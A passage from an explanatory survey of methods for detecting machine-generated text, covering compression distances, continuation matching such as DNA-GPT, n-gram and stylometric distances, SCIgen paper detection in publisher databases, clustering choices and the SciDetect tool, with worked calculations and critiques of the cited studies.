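Omitting a word increases the distance more than replacing one, but the measure does not break down. At λ = 0.95, an omission affects words further back in the text because the discounting reaches further ahead.

Fahrenberg and colleagues suggested a fix based on the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps of neighbouring items needed to turn one sequence into another. They built it into an experimental version of their program. They also proposed replacing the penalty of 0 or 1 with a graded one from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, so that "method" and "methods" would no longer count as entirely different.

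### Distances from compression

File compression offers another way to match sequences of any length. The program gzip shortens a file by replacing a string of characters that has already occurred with a short pointer to the earlier occurrence. If an analyst joins text B to the end of text A and compresses the result, gzip saves space wherever B repeats phrases from A. The normalised compression distance turns this saving into a number:

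> NCD(A, B) = (C(AB) − min(C(A), C(B))) / max(C(A), C(B))

C(A) is the size of A after compression, and AB is the two texts joined. If A compresses to 4,000 bytes, B to 5,000 and the joined file to 8,400, the distance is (8,400 − 4,000)/5,000, or 0.88. If B had nothing in common with A, the joined file would take about 9,000 bytes and the distance would be about 1. The distance between two copies of the same text is close to 0.

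Comparing texts by compression needs no tokens, lemmatisation or choice of n, but it has its own settings. Gzip looks back only 32 kilobytes, or about 5,500 English words. When it compresses two joined 10,000-word papers, A and B, it compares almost none of the second half of B with A. Newer programs such as Zstandard can look much further back.

A stronger compressor does not necessarily give a better distance. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) cites work by Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff, who replaced ordinary compression programs with language models and got better compression but less accurate classification.

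Detection research also uses compression on texts on their own, without comparing them to others. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) defines the compression ratio as the size of the gzip file divided by the size of the original, and calculates it for longer and longer openings of each text. Short texts have higher ratios than long ones by the same writer because gzip has less earlier material to point back to.

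*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that human texts compressed to 0.541 of their size on average and machine texts to 0.587, although one might expect machine text to be more regular and so to compress better. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, still predicted the machine texts better. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 30.2 on the machine texts and 40.0 on the human ones.

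The two findings are compatible. Gzip shortens a text only where it repeats itself, while a language model also predicts phrases well if they are common in the language at large. Machine prose can avoid repeating itself and still phrase everything in the most usual way. The ratio is a weak test for a single text because the gap of 0.046 is about as large as the spread within each group (0.03 for the human texts and 0.04 for the machine texts).

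### Comparing a text with a model's own continuations

The methods so far compare the questioned text with existing texts. In 2023 researchers began using the suspected model to write the reference texts. *DNA-GPT* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) cuts the questioned text in the middle, has the model write several new endings from the first part, and counts the n-grams they share with the original ending. The overlap should be larger if the model wrote the original than if a person did. An analyst with access to the model's probabilities can compare those instead of counting n-grams.

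The approach does much of the matching that a reference collection requires, because the new endings have the same subject, genre and length as the questioned text. Milička and colleagues used nearly the same request to build their collections of machine text. Yang and colleagues tested the approach on four English datasets and one German dataset, using three OpenAI models, of which GPT-4 was the newest, and two open models. None of these models is still current. The approach separated human from machine text better than a classifier that OpenAI had trained on a very large number of texts.

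Matching longer sequences works better when the model's choices are more predictable. Suppose two runs of a model that have written the same words so far agree on the next word 90% of the time. They will then agree on the next four words 66% of the time. If they agree on the next word only half the time, they will agree on the next four 6% of the time, and the model's second text will overlap with its first little more than a person's text would.

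*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) supports this. The study retested DNA-GPT, generating the new versions at temperatures of 0.7 and 1. Results were poor except where a low temperature or a low "top-p", which excludes improbable words, kept the model close to its most probable words. The study notes that its conditions were far from those the method was meant for.

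When *ExaGPT* (2025) used DNA-GPT as a baseline, it followed the settings that Yang and colleagues had found favourable: ten new endings for closed models and five for open ones, at the same temperature as the text being tested, and with the original prompt known. These conditions are generous, because a teacher with a suspicious essay doesn't know the temperature or the prompt, and often doesn't know the model.

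Overlap can also be high because the model memorised a passage from its training data and reproduces the human author's ending almost word for word. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) uses this to test whether a text was in the training data, using only the model's output, and reports that the method beats others with the same limited access. Because of memorisation, an essay that quotes the US Declaration of Independence at length could look machine-made under continuation matching. The analyst should remove quotations and well-known passages first, as with Luke's neighbours in Savoy's table.

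ExaGPT stays closer to ordinary n-gram matching. It looks up parts of the questioned text in a collection of human and machine texts and checks whether the closest matches are human or machine-written. The analyst can then read those matches. Most other successors still compare a text with variants of itself, but they use a model's probabilities instead of n-gram counts. *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026) groups DNA-GPT with methods such as DetectGPT, which makes small changes to a text. It also describes DNA-DetectLLM, which measures how much a text must be repaired to become what a model would ideally have written.

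*Variation is the Key* (2026) proposes having a model rewrite the text several times, on the grounds that rewriting changes machine text less than human text. It measures the change by how far the perplexities of the rewritten versions are from the original's. It argues for this approach because n-gram statistics and other simple features, it says, no longer work against models that write so much like people.

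Rewriting and resampling can fail when the detector does not have the prompt. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, found that detectors that resample text do better than simpler statistics when the model has merely continued a passage, but fail badly when it has followed an instruction and the analyst does not know which model it was. They attribute this to the detector having to resample without the instruction, which makes its samples differ from the original even when a machine wrote both. Nearly all the text people request from chatbots is written in response to an instruction, and a teacher or editor sees only the response.

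## Word frequencies against longer matches: what the experiments show

Longer matches preserve some word order, which single-word counts discard. Whether this helped them detect generated text better depended on the generator in experiments with SCIgen's grammar, Markov chains and language models that imitated diaries. Some of the results also depended as much on the design of the experiment as on the distance.

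### SCIgen papers among genuine ones

In their first experiment, Fahrenberg and colleagues compared 42 genuine papers with eight generated by SCIgen, four of them under the name Ike Antkare. They calculated the global distance between all 1,225 pairs at eleven values of λ, from 0, where only single words count, to 0.95, where long matches get most of the weight. The table gives the smallest and largest distances for each kind of pair at three of these values.

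| Pairs | Number | λ = 0 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two generated papers** | 28 | 0.26–0.38 | 0.63–0.71 | 0.81–0.86 |
| **Two genuine papers** | 861 | 0.23–0.55 | 0.68–0.78 | 0.86–0.90 |
| **One of each** | 336 | 0.44–0.58 | 0.76–0.80 | 0.89–0.92 |

At λ = 0, no two generated papers are more than 0.38 apart, and no generated paper is closer than 0.44 to a genuine one, so the nearest neighbour of every generated paper is another generated paper. The same is true at λ = 0.95, with distances of 0.86 and 0.89, and at every value in between. An analyst who already has some SCIgen papers gains nothing from longer matches here, because single words alone produce no errors.

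Longer matches do help an analyst who has no SCIgen papers and must spot suspiciously similar papers. At λ = 0, the closest pair in the collection is two genuine papers on timed automata (mathematical models of systems with clocks), published two years apart with one author in common. They are only 0.23 apart, so any threshold low enough to avoid flagging them would flag no generated pairs either. At λ = 0.95 they are 0.87 apart, further than any two generated papers, because they use the same technical vocabulary in different sentences, whereas SCIgen repeats whole phrases.

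Fahrenberg and colleagues concluded that separation is stronger at high λ. That is right for spotting a group without known examples, but the experiment has three weaknesses. It included only eight generated papers, all from one program. It did not test Labbé's distance, which differs from the measure at λ = 0. And every generated paper was shorter than every genuine one. A genuine paper of 2,000 words would also have been far from the rest by the global distance, but the collection contained none, so we cannot tell how much of the gap between 0.38 and 0.44 comes from length.

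The second experiment compared 100 generated papers of controlled length, half of them from the Markov chain program, with the 97 arXiv papers. The researchers had found the arXiv papers by searching for authors named Smith, which partly explains why the subjects varied so much. Trees based on average distances were inconclusive at all four values of λ, including 0. Ward clustering, which at each step joins the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups, clearly separated the three kinds of paper. The clustering method therefore mattered more than λ.

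The researchers saw a benefit from a high λ only in picking out similar arXiv papers. For instance, two papers on planning paths for teams of robots had the same authors and nearly the same title, and their similarity showed much more clearly at λ = 0.95 than at lower values. They probably share whole passages, while the two papers on timed automata do not.

### Why single words are enough for SCIgen

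SCIgen's weak point is its vocabulary. Labbé and colleagues counted the distinct words in every stretch of 10,000 tokens in several collections and averaged the counts.

| Source | Types per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| **Tony Blair's speeches** | 2,277 |
| **Human computer-science papers** | 2,178 |
| **Obama's State of the Union addresses** | 2,022 |
| **SCIgen** | 1,539 |
| **SCIgen's physics version** | 1,433 |
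| **Mathgen** | 1,254 |
| **Propgen, a generator of grant proposals** | 603 |

Papers from Mathgen and the physics version average fewer than 3,000 tokens, so a stretch of 10,000 tokens covers several of them. Such a stretch contains few distinct words because the papers reuse each other's vocabulary. This reuse makes two papers from the same program close by any measure based on single words, while the average 1-gram distance between SCIgen papers and human texts was 0.62.

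Labbé and colleagues then computed ROUGE distances (1 minus the ROUGE score) on 62 texts written by these generators and by people. ROUGE-1, which matches single words, grouped the texts correctly except for the Markov chain speeches. Human computer-science papers were closer to Obama's speeches (a distance of 0.65) than to SCIgen's papers (about 0.75) or the grant proposals (0.74).

Text length probably explains part of that contrast. The human papers and Obama's speeches both average a little over 8,000 tokens, while the grant proposals average about 3,300. When an F-score compares texts of 3,300 and 8,500 tokens, it cannot exceed 0.56, so the distance is at least 0.44 even if every word of the shorter text has a match. The speeches are not affected by this minimum. The 1-gram distance is the safer measure for a claim of this kind.

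ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-3 also grouped the texts correctly, but the distances between groups were much higher. Labbé and colleagues suggested that generators vary the sequence of words a great deal but the words themselves very little. A grammar is designed to do this. For example, if a rule has one slot for an adjective and one for a noun, with 20 options each, the program can write 400 different pairs from 40 words. Two papers that use the rule often will share nearly all the words but far fewer of the pairs.

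To identify a SCIgen paper, an analyst needs SCIgen papers to be closer to each other than to anything else. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-3 met that condition, so high distances between groups are not necessarily a fault. But once most of these distances are near 1, the analyst can no longer see from the tree that one generator comes closer to human writing than another, or that a text of unknown origin lies between two groups.

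### Removing the most common words

Labbé and colleagues repeated the ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L comparisons without stop-words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". Distances within the groups rose, but SCIgen papers were slightly easier to tell from the other texts, and the grant proposals were further from everything else.

Distances rise when stop-words are removed because almost any two English texts share most of their stop-words. Suppose two 1,000-word texts each contain 450 stop-words, of which 400 match, and 550 other words, of which 150 match. With all the words, the distance is 1 − 550/1,000, or 0.45. Without the stop-words, it is 1 − 150/550, or 0.73. The removed matches are weak evidence of where the texts came from.

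Labbé and colleagues took the scattering as support for a suggestion by Paul Ginsparg, the founder of arXiv, that stop-words are part of SCIgen's signature. This evidence is weak, because removing stop-words would also increase the distances within a group of human papers. Removing them is reasonable when looking for text from a program that uses very few technical terms. It is a bad idea when the suspected source is a language model, which has a huge vocabulary and may be detectable by its use of common words.

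### Markov chains

The ROUGE scores did no better than the 1-gram distance at separating the Markov chain speeches from Obama's own. Labbé and colleagues had expected ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-3 to be particularly suitable, but a Markov chain copies its short sequences from the training text, so these scores mostly reflect the resemblance. ROUGE-L also failed to separate the two sets of speeches.

The researchers suspected that the program had fitted its training text too closely. The design made the problem worse because it compared the generated speeches with the same five speeches used for training. A genuine sixth address would have brought new subjects and phrases, and would probably have been further from the five than the generated speeches were. For an analyst who has the likely training texts, the warning sign is therefore an unusually small distance to them.

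Fahrenberg and colleagues did separate their Markov chain papers from genuine ones, but this does not contradict the result for Obama, because they left the 42 training papers out of the comparison. The Markov chain papers may have formed a group because they shared the vocabulary of those 42 papers. Including the 42 papers would have tested this. If the generated papers had grouped with them, the tree would have been sorting papers by source and subject rather than by whether a machine wrote them.

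Raising λ also removed one sign that could have identified the Markov chain papers as machine-generated. At λ = 0, they were about as close to each other as the SCIgen papers were, but at 0.95 the distances between them were more like those between arXiv papers. The program takes all its words from one source, so its papers share a vocabulary, but the source contains so many phrases that two papers seldom share a long one. SCIgen has only a small stock of words and phrases.

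### Russian diaries and fine-tuned models

Language models are a harder test because they have neither a small vocabulary nor fixed phrases. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, compared eleven collections of Russian diary entries, each with 500 texts:

- Three were human: the diary of the writer Mikhail Prishvin, entries by 20 other authors from three centuries, and "work diaries" by more than a hundred people.
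- Four came from models, among them GPT-3.5, that received two of Prishvin's entries and a request for another in his name.
- Three came from Mistral-7B, a small open model, after the researchers had fine-tuned it on each of the human collections in turn. They used LoRA, a method that adjusts less than 1% of a model's parameters.
- One came from the same model after training on pairs of texts, with an entry by Prishvin as the preferred text and one by someone else as the rejected text. This method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.

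The researchers kept 6,000 tokens from each collection, took the 1,000 most frequent words or trigrams, and clustered the collections by Delta. They scored each result with the adjusted Rand index. This index counts the pairs of items that a clustering and the true grouping both put together, then corrects for the number expected by chance:

> adjusted Rand index = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

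A perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping scores about 0.

| Method | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| **Cosine Delta, trigrams** | 0.70 |
| **Burrows's Delta, single words** | 0.53 |
| **Trained classifier (RuModernBERT)** | 0.28 |
| **Cosine Delta, single words** | 0.12 |

These scores seem to rest on only eleven items, one for each collection. Eleven items make 55 pairs, of which 12 belong together if the true groups have three, four, three and one members. With trigrams, the researchers report a single error: the fine-tuned imitation of Prishvin joined the four collections from prompted models. The groups then have three, five, two and one members, which makes 14 pairs, 10 of them correct. The number of correct pairs expected by chance is 12 × 14/55, or 3.05, and the maximum is the average of 12 and 14, which is 13. The index is therefore (10 − 3.05)/(13 − 3.05), or 0.70, which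 matches the reported result. Eleven items in these groups can also produce the other three scores.

The best score, from trigram cosine Delta, therefore means one misplaced collection out of eleven. The method put that collection among other machine-written texts, so it still separated human from machine writing without error. But the ranking of the methods could have changed if one or two collections had been placed differently.

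The comparison between Delta and the classifier is hard to interpret because they received different amounts of text. The classifier, RuModernBERT, is a neural network that the researchers trained on 1,000 texts to sort single texts into human, prompted, LoRA and DPO. Delta received 6,000 tokens of each collection at once, far more than a single diary entry contains. The scores therefore do not show that Delta would beat the classifier for a teacher or editor who has only one short text.

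The comparison between kinds of Delta is fairer, since every version received the same tokens. Switching from single words to trigrams raised cosine Delta's score from 0.12 to 0.70. However, the researchers tried single words, pairs and trigrams with both distance measures, and reported scores for only three of the six combinations. They gave no score for trigrams with the original Burrows formula, so it is unclear whether trigrams help in general or only help cosine Delta. The 0.12 is strange, because cosine Delta has worked well with single words on novels. Eight of the eleven collections here were machine-written, which may have distorted the averages that cosine Delta relies on.

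So little text also contains few repeated trigrams. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) found 26,714 different trigrams among the 28,644 in the opening of an American autobiography, *The Education of Henry Adams*, so at most 1,930 could have occurred more than once. The Russian collections had 66,000 tokens altogether, so a list of 1,000 trigrams probably included phrases that occurred only a few times.

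Burrows's Delta with single words easily picked out the texts from prompted models and from the DPO model, but it could not tell the texts from the fine-tuned LoRA models from the human diaries they imitated. The score of 0.53 is consistent with this, since it is the score that results if the prompted and DPO collections are separate and the human and LoRA collections are mixed.

The LoRA texts did not read like good imitations. One describes a doctor with green teeth and a dead face, and some contain words that do not exist. A prompted model wrote a coherent entry about getting up early to watch the sunrise, but in a style nothing like Prishvin's. Fine-tuning had moved the model's word frequencies close to those of the diaries, but its texts still had little content, and Delta measures only the frequencies. The Markov chain speeches similarly passed as genuine on word counts. The diary result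 is more worrying because Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya compared the imitations with human entries held out of training.

They attribute the success of trigrams to connecting phrases, such as the Russian for "about the fact that", which they think models fail to reproduce consistently. They support this with short passages in which the frequent trigrams of the human text contain more connecting words than those of the imitation. These passages only illustrate the explanation, and listing how much each trigram contributes to the distance would have tested it better.

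The researchers also tried trigram cosine Delta on data from RuATD, a 2022 Russian competition in detecting generated text. They merged the texts into 14 items, one for each of 13 models and one for all the human texts. In the resulting tree, the human item stood apart from the models, and related models formed groups. With only one human item, though, the tree could not show that human texts resemble each other more than they resemble machine texts. All the models in the study are now old, and Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya warn that stronger ones might imitate a writer better.

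### French fiction and Japanese public comments

Two recent projects in other languages show that which features work best depends on the question. In *Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts*, Pawłowski and Walkowiak (2026) took 744 samples from twentieth-century French novels, each of 15,000 to 20,000 characters. They had five models summarise each sample in 500 words and then write a story from the summary in the author's style, which gave 3,255 machine texts. They classified each text by its five nearest neighbours, using between 5 and 5,000 of the most frequent words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to three questions.

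| Words in the list | Human or machine? | Human, or which model? | Which human author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 82.7 | 45.0 | 21.1 |
| **20** | 94.6 | 74.1 | 57.0 |
| **100** | 96.9 | 81.8 | 73.4 |
| **1,000** | 94.0 | 67.0 | 87.4 |
| **5,000** | 88.8 | 42.1 | 89.0 |

Since 81% of the texts are machine-written, always answering "machine" would be right 81% of the time. Accuracy is barely higher than that with five words but much higher with 100. Beyond 100 words, accuracy falls for telling human from machine writing but keeps rising for identifying the human author.

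The reason is probably the plot. Words far down the list include the names and places of a particular novel, which the summaries carried over into the machine versions. With a list of 5,000 words, a machine's retelling is close to the original scene, so the nearest neighbours come from the same story whoever wrote them. The classifier attributed machine texts to the imitated author 29% of the time with 100 words and 86% with 5,000, which is consistent with this explanation. The author is also easier to identify than for a new book, because each novel supplied about ten samples.

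Pawłowski and Walkowiak did not test sequences of words, but a series of Japanese studies did test grammatical sequences. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, compared 100 public comments on government policy with 350 comments from seven models. They counted three things:

- function words on their own
- pairs of neighbouring word classes, such as a noun followed by a particle
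- phrase patterns, which keep the function words of a phrase but replace each noun or verb with the name of its class

On maps of the distances between texts, each feature generally separated human from machine comments, and all three combined separated them completely. A classifier that used the combination correctly classified 99.8% of the texts.

A follow-up by Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, *Detecting “large language models fingerprint” for Japanese texts generated by six LLMs* (2026), used the same features to tell the models apart. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, identified the right model for 290 of 300 texts using function words, 289 using phrase patterns, and 292 using either pairs of word classes or the combined features. These differences are too small to rank the features. With XGBoost, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors,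 function words did best. Their F1 score, which balances missed texts against wrong attributions, was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for phrase patterns and 0.88 for pairs of word classes. Word order added little or nothing with either classifier.

### How varied language models' words and phrases are

A low count of types was enough to identify SCIgen text. Language models are harder to judge by vocabulary because the result depends on whether the analyst counts types within one text or across many. Massaro took 8 million tokens of text from various models and a random 8 million tokens of human text, and counted the types at each n-gram length. The last two columns give the share of n-grams that had occurred earlier in the collection.

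| n | Types, human | Types, models | Repeats, human | Repeats, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 122,758 | 46,260 | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| **2** | 1,923,405 | 1,249,862 | 74.5% | 83.5% |
| **3** | 4,645,899 | 3,389,498 | 34.4% | 52.7% |
| **4** | 5,892,513 | 4,647,626 | 11.3% | 31.2% |

Massaro concludes that the difference between human and machine text grows with the length of the sequence. This is true of repeats, since machine text repeats 4-grams almost three times as often. But in the number of types, the difference appears to shrink, since the models used 38% as many distinct single words as people did and 79% as many distinct 4-grams. The two columns of types also depend on the choice of texts. If the models answered a limited set of prompts while the human texts covered more subjects, the models would have used fewer distinct words for that reason alone.

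Phrases that distinguish the collections may be too rare to help classify a single text. The models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times, or about once in 2,900 tokens, and the people wrote it 870 times, or about once in 9,200. A 1,000-word essay by either will probably not contain the phrase.

Within a single text, language models can use a more varied vocabulary than people. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared 120 machine texts with 240 human ones. The machine texts scored 43.0 and the human texts 38.5 on a moving-window average of word variety. The machine texts also repeated words at close range less than half as often. Models seem to avoid repeating words within a text while drawing on the same vocabulary across texts. An analyst who looks for SCIgen's limited vocabulary in a single essay could therefore misclassify it.

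Lexical variety remains useful as long as the analyst learns from samples whether machine-generated text has more or less of it than human writing. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), lexical diversity and entropy, which measures how unpredictable a text is, were among the five most useful of 14 features in nearly every test. The usefulness of the others, such as readability and text length, varied with the kind of text and the model. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) likewise reports that the value of features other than lexical richness depends strongly on the text and the model.

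### Choosing the features

If the analyst has samples of output from a grammar-based program such as SCIgen, the 1-gram distance is the better first choice for detecting it. Without samples, longer matches are worth adding because they separate papers that merely share a specialty. They also find recycled passages, which single-word frequencies can miss when papers cover the same subject.

For text generated by a Markov chain, the choice of reference texts matters more than the choice of distance. If the analyst can guess the training texts, shared sequences longer than the chain's memory will reveal the copying. Otherwise, no distance in these experiments is reliable.

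For a language model that only answered a prompt, a short list of common words is a good start. The French results support using about 100 words for samples of a few thousand words. Single words also distinguish much newer models. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Burrows's Delta placed each Claude, GPT and Gemini model nearest to another model from the same company, in every kind of text. For a model fine-tuned on the supposed author's writing, trigrams are the only word-based feature here that has worked. Because that result comes from one small study with 6,000 tokens per collection, trigrams should supplement single words, not replace them.

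Simpler features work better on short texts. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) treats a text as a chain of steps between a few states, and compares simple chains, in which each step depends on one earlier state, with longer chains, in which it depends on several. With six states, the simple chain has 36 possible steps to estimate, and a chain that uses three earlier states has 1,296. A paragraph of 150 tokens has at most 149 steps, so most of the 1,296 never occur in it. The simple chain detected machine text better, and was still clearly ahead when the longer chains had more reference paragraphs.

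Character sequences are another option for short texts. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) studies personal narratives that average 244 words. Because Delta is less suited to texts of that length, the study relies mainly on sequences of two to four characters and uses Delta only as a further check. A text of 244 words has well over a thousand characters, so it yields several times as many character sequences as word sequences.

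When there is enough text, computing both kinds of distance takes little compute, and comparing them can suggest why papers are similar. Papers that are close by single words but far apart by long sequences probably share a subject, an author or an imitated vocabulary, as with the timed-automata papers and the fine-tuned diaries. Papers that are close on both measures probably share a template or copied passages, and the analyst can tell which by reading the longest matches.

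## Turning distances into a verdict

An analyst with a table of distances still has to decide which texts to call machine-generated. The simplest rule is to give each text the same label as its nearest neighbour. The analyst can also set a maximum distance and leave a text unclassified if its nearest neighbour is farther away. Clustering instead groups the whole collection at once.

### Nearest neighbours and a maximum distance

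Suppose a questioned paper is 0.58 from the closest SCIgen paper in the reference collection and 0.61 from the closest human one. The nearest-neighbour rule attributes it to SCIgen. But SCIgen papers of about 3,000 tokens are typically 0.38 apart, while SCIgen papers and human texts are 0.62 apart on average. The questioned paper is almost as far from SCIgen as human writing usually is, and it may be far from the human references only because they cover other subjects.

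A maximum distance prevents this mistake. Labbé (2024), in *Détection d’articles scientifiques générés automatiquement*, starts from the distance between the questioned text t and the closest SCIgen paper f:

> δ(t) = min D(t, f)

If δ(t) is below the cut-off, SCIgen may have written the text. Otherwise the analyst has to consider other sources, such as a person, Mathgen, a Markov chain or a language model. The comparison needs only SCIgen samples, but human texts matter when the analyst chooses the cut-off.

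The smallest distance also depends on the number of samples. A human paper has ten times as many chances of a close match with 500 SCIgen papers in the collection as with 50, so adding samples can lower its δ but never raise it. An analyst who enlarges the collection has to set the cut-off again.

Some classifiers take a vote among several neighbours, as Pawłowski and Walkowiak did with five. This protects against a single mislabelled reference text. It also requires enough samples of every suspected generator, because a program with only two papers in the collection can never have a majority of five.

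### Clustering and the choice of linkage

Building a tree requires a way of measuring the distance between two groups of texts, known as the linkage. Average linkage, which produced the tree of Molière's plays, takes the mean of all the distances between members of one group and members of the other. Ward linkage instead gives every possible merger a cost and makes the cheapest one:

> cost = n(A) × n(B) / (n(A) + n(B)) × (distance between the groups' centres)²

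Here n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of texts in the two groups. The two linkages can build different trees from the same distances. Take nine invented papers:

- Four are from SCIgen and are all 0.30 from each other.
- Four are technical papers by people and are all 0.40 from each other. Each is 0.50 from every SCIgen paper.
- One is a position paper by a person, 0.55 from every technical paper and 0.60 from every SCIgen paper.

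Both linkages first put the SCIgen papers in one group and the technical papers in another. Three mergers are then possible.

| Merger | Average linkage | Ward cost |
|---|---|---|
| **SCIgen papers + technical papers** | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| **Technical papers + position paper** | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| **SCIgen papers + position paper** | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The first Ward cost starts with the squared distance between the groups, 0.25. From this the analyst subtracts half the average squared distance inside each group, counting each text's zero distance from itself. These halves are 0.034 and 0.060, which leaves 0.156. Multiplying by the size factor, 4 × 4/8 = 2, gives a cost of 0.31.

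Average linkage joins the SCIgen papers to the technical papers and adds the position paper last, so cutting the tree into two groups leaves that human-written paper alone in one group. Ward linkage attaches the position paper to the technical papers, so the same cut separates the machine-generated papers from the human-written ones. The results differ because Ward's size factor is only 0.8 when a single text joins a group of four.

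This probably explains why Fahrenberg and colleagues got inconclusive trees from average linkage but clear ones from Ward linkage on the same 197 papers, since many of the varied arXiv papers were far from everything else. In the first experiment, where the genuine papers were more alike, both linkages isolated the generated ones. With average linkage and a discounting factor of 0.95, the eight generated papers had formed one group at a height of 0.85, while all 42 genuine papers were still separate.

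Ward linkage has the opposite weakness when the fakes are few. Suppose a publisher clusters 1,000 genuine papers and two SCIgen papers, with the same squared distance of 0.156 between the two groups' centres as in the example. Joining the two fakes to the rest increases the within-cluster sum of squares by about 2 × 0.156, or 0.31. If the genuine papers fall into two halves of 500 whose centres are just 0.05 apart, joining the halves increases it by 250 × 0.0025, or 0.63. The top split of the tree then separates two research areas, with the fakes somewhere inside one of them. Fahrenberg and colleagues had 100 generated papers among 197, which suited Ward linkage well.

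A tight branch in a clustering tree is also weak evidence on its own. Labbé and colleagues found that Obama's real State of the Union addresses joined at about the same height as papers from a single generator. Clustering is useful for finding candidates in a collection, but for a verdict on one text, a nearest-neighbour test with a maximum distance is safer because adding unrelated human papers to the collection does not change the result.

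### SCIgen papers in IEEE's database

Labbé and Labbé's 2013 study of fake papers in computer science used all three rules. Four papers in one conference's proceedings turned out to come from SCIgen. Labbé and Labbé then used the "More Like This" function in the database of IEEE, the engineers' association that had published the proceedings, to retrieve 122 papers, 81 of which also came from SCIgen. This two-thirds share is not an estimate for the whole database, because the search favoured papers similar to known fakes.

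The nearest-neighbour rule caught all 650 papers that Labbé and Labbé knew came from SCIgen or its physics version. To check for false positives, they also ran it on 15,338 papers from arXiv, and it assigned nine of them to SCIgen, or about one in 1,700. Eight of the nine were not in English. A paper in French or Spanish is far from every English text, so its nearest neighbour is nearly random.

Labbé and Labbé set a maximum distance of about 0.55. Most SCIgen papers are far inside this limit, which is nearer to the average distance between SCIgen and human texts (0.62) than to the typical distance between SCIgen papers (0.38). The limit is generous enough to catch a paper that was 0.52 from its nearest SCIgen text and took at least 30% of its content from SCIgen.

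The figures fit together. If a share x of a paper comes from SCIgen and a person wrote the rest, its distance from a typical SCIgen paper is at most about:

> 0.38x + 0.62(1 − x)

With x at 0.3, this gives 0.55. A paper with 10% SCIgen text would be about 0.60 away and would pass, so Nguyen and Labbé later turned to testing single sentences.

The sample sizes, 650 SCIgen papers and 15,338 arXiv papers, also limit confidence in the error rates. When a test on n texts produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That upper bound is about 0.5% for the SCIgen papers. For the arXiv papers, it would be about one in 5,000 even if the limit of 0.55 removed every error. Labbé gives a risk below one in 100,000 for a SCIgen verdict under the cut-off rule. Establishing a figure that low would take about 300,000 genuine papers without a mistake, or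 an assumption about how the distances of human papers are spread.

The arXiv papers also can't serve as an independent test of the 0.55 limit, because Labbé and Labbé chose it after seeing their results. The harm is probably small, because they adjusted a single number using thousands of papers.

Labbé and Labbé also tried three common alternatives to their distance. The Jaccard measure divides the number of types two texts share by the number of types in either, so it ignores how often a word occurs. The cosine measure uses the angle between the two lists of word counts, and the Euclidean measure squares the differences between the counts and adds them up. They applied each measure to the 122 papers from the IEEE database by the nearest-neighbour rule, and also used each to draw trees. The trees from the cosine and Euclidean measures did not group the Ike Antkare papers together, although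 SCIgen had generated all of them.

Squaring the differences is a likely reason the Euclidean distance failed. In the earlier example, one text had 100 more occurrences of "the", and each text had 1,000 unmatched words. The unmatched words counted for 20 times as much as "the" in the 1-gram distance. In the Euclidean distance, "the" contributes 100², or 10,000, and the 2,000 unmatched words contribute one each if none is repeated, so "the" counts for five times as much as all of them together. SCIgen is most recognisable by its small vocabulary, which a measure dominated by a few common words detects poorly.

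Labbé and colleagues reported that more than a hundred SCIgen papers were found in IEEE's database and 16 in Springer's in 2012 and 2013, and the two publishers withdrew more than 120 papers as a result. According to Nature (2014), Labbé could not be certain he had found them all, because he had no way to automatically download every paper from the subscription databases.

### SciDetect

Springer learned in February 2014 that it had published 18 SCIgen articles, and contacted Labbé. It then paid for Tien Nguyen, a doctoral student in Labbé's team, who developed SciDetect. Springer announced the program in *SciDetect discovers fake scientific papers* (2015). SciDetect reads a paper as a PDF or XML file, compares it with a collection of papers generated by SCIgen, its physics version and Mathgen, and reports whether all or parts of the paper look generated.

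The method is nearest-neighbour classification with maximum distances as thresholds. In *Engineering a Tool to Detect Automatically Generated Papers*, Nguyen and Labbé compared it with other ways of classifying generated papers. Users can adjust the thresholds to suit their purpose. An editor who reads every flagged paper can use a high threshold, since checking a false positive takes only a few minutes, but an archive that rejects papers automatically needs a low one. Each generator also needs its own threshold, because Mathgen's papers, which have a smaller vocabulary, are likely to be closer to each other than SCIgen's are.

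Springer ran the program in its production workflow to check papers that had already passed peer review. Labbé warned that software could not replace reviewers. Université Grenoble Alpes distributes the program under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The program's use led to the retraction of hundreds of papers, according to the medical magazine Proto (2022).

Like any method that compares texts with known samples, SciDetect cannot detect a new generator's output until someone adds samples of it to the collection. Someone also has to run the check. Labbé shows a Mathgen paper that appeared on arXiv in 2022, seven years after SciDetect became able to recognise Mathgen papers.

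### Searching a large collection

Calculating the distance to every paper in a large library is slow. Williams and Giles, in *On the Use of Similarity Search to Detect Fake Scientific Papers*, treated the problem as a search instead. They mixed 100 SCIgen papers into 43,390 genuine computer-science papers and used ten more SCIgen papers as queries, one at a time. The search returned every paper that shared at least one feature with the query and ranked the results by cosine similarity.

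They tried four kinds of feature:

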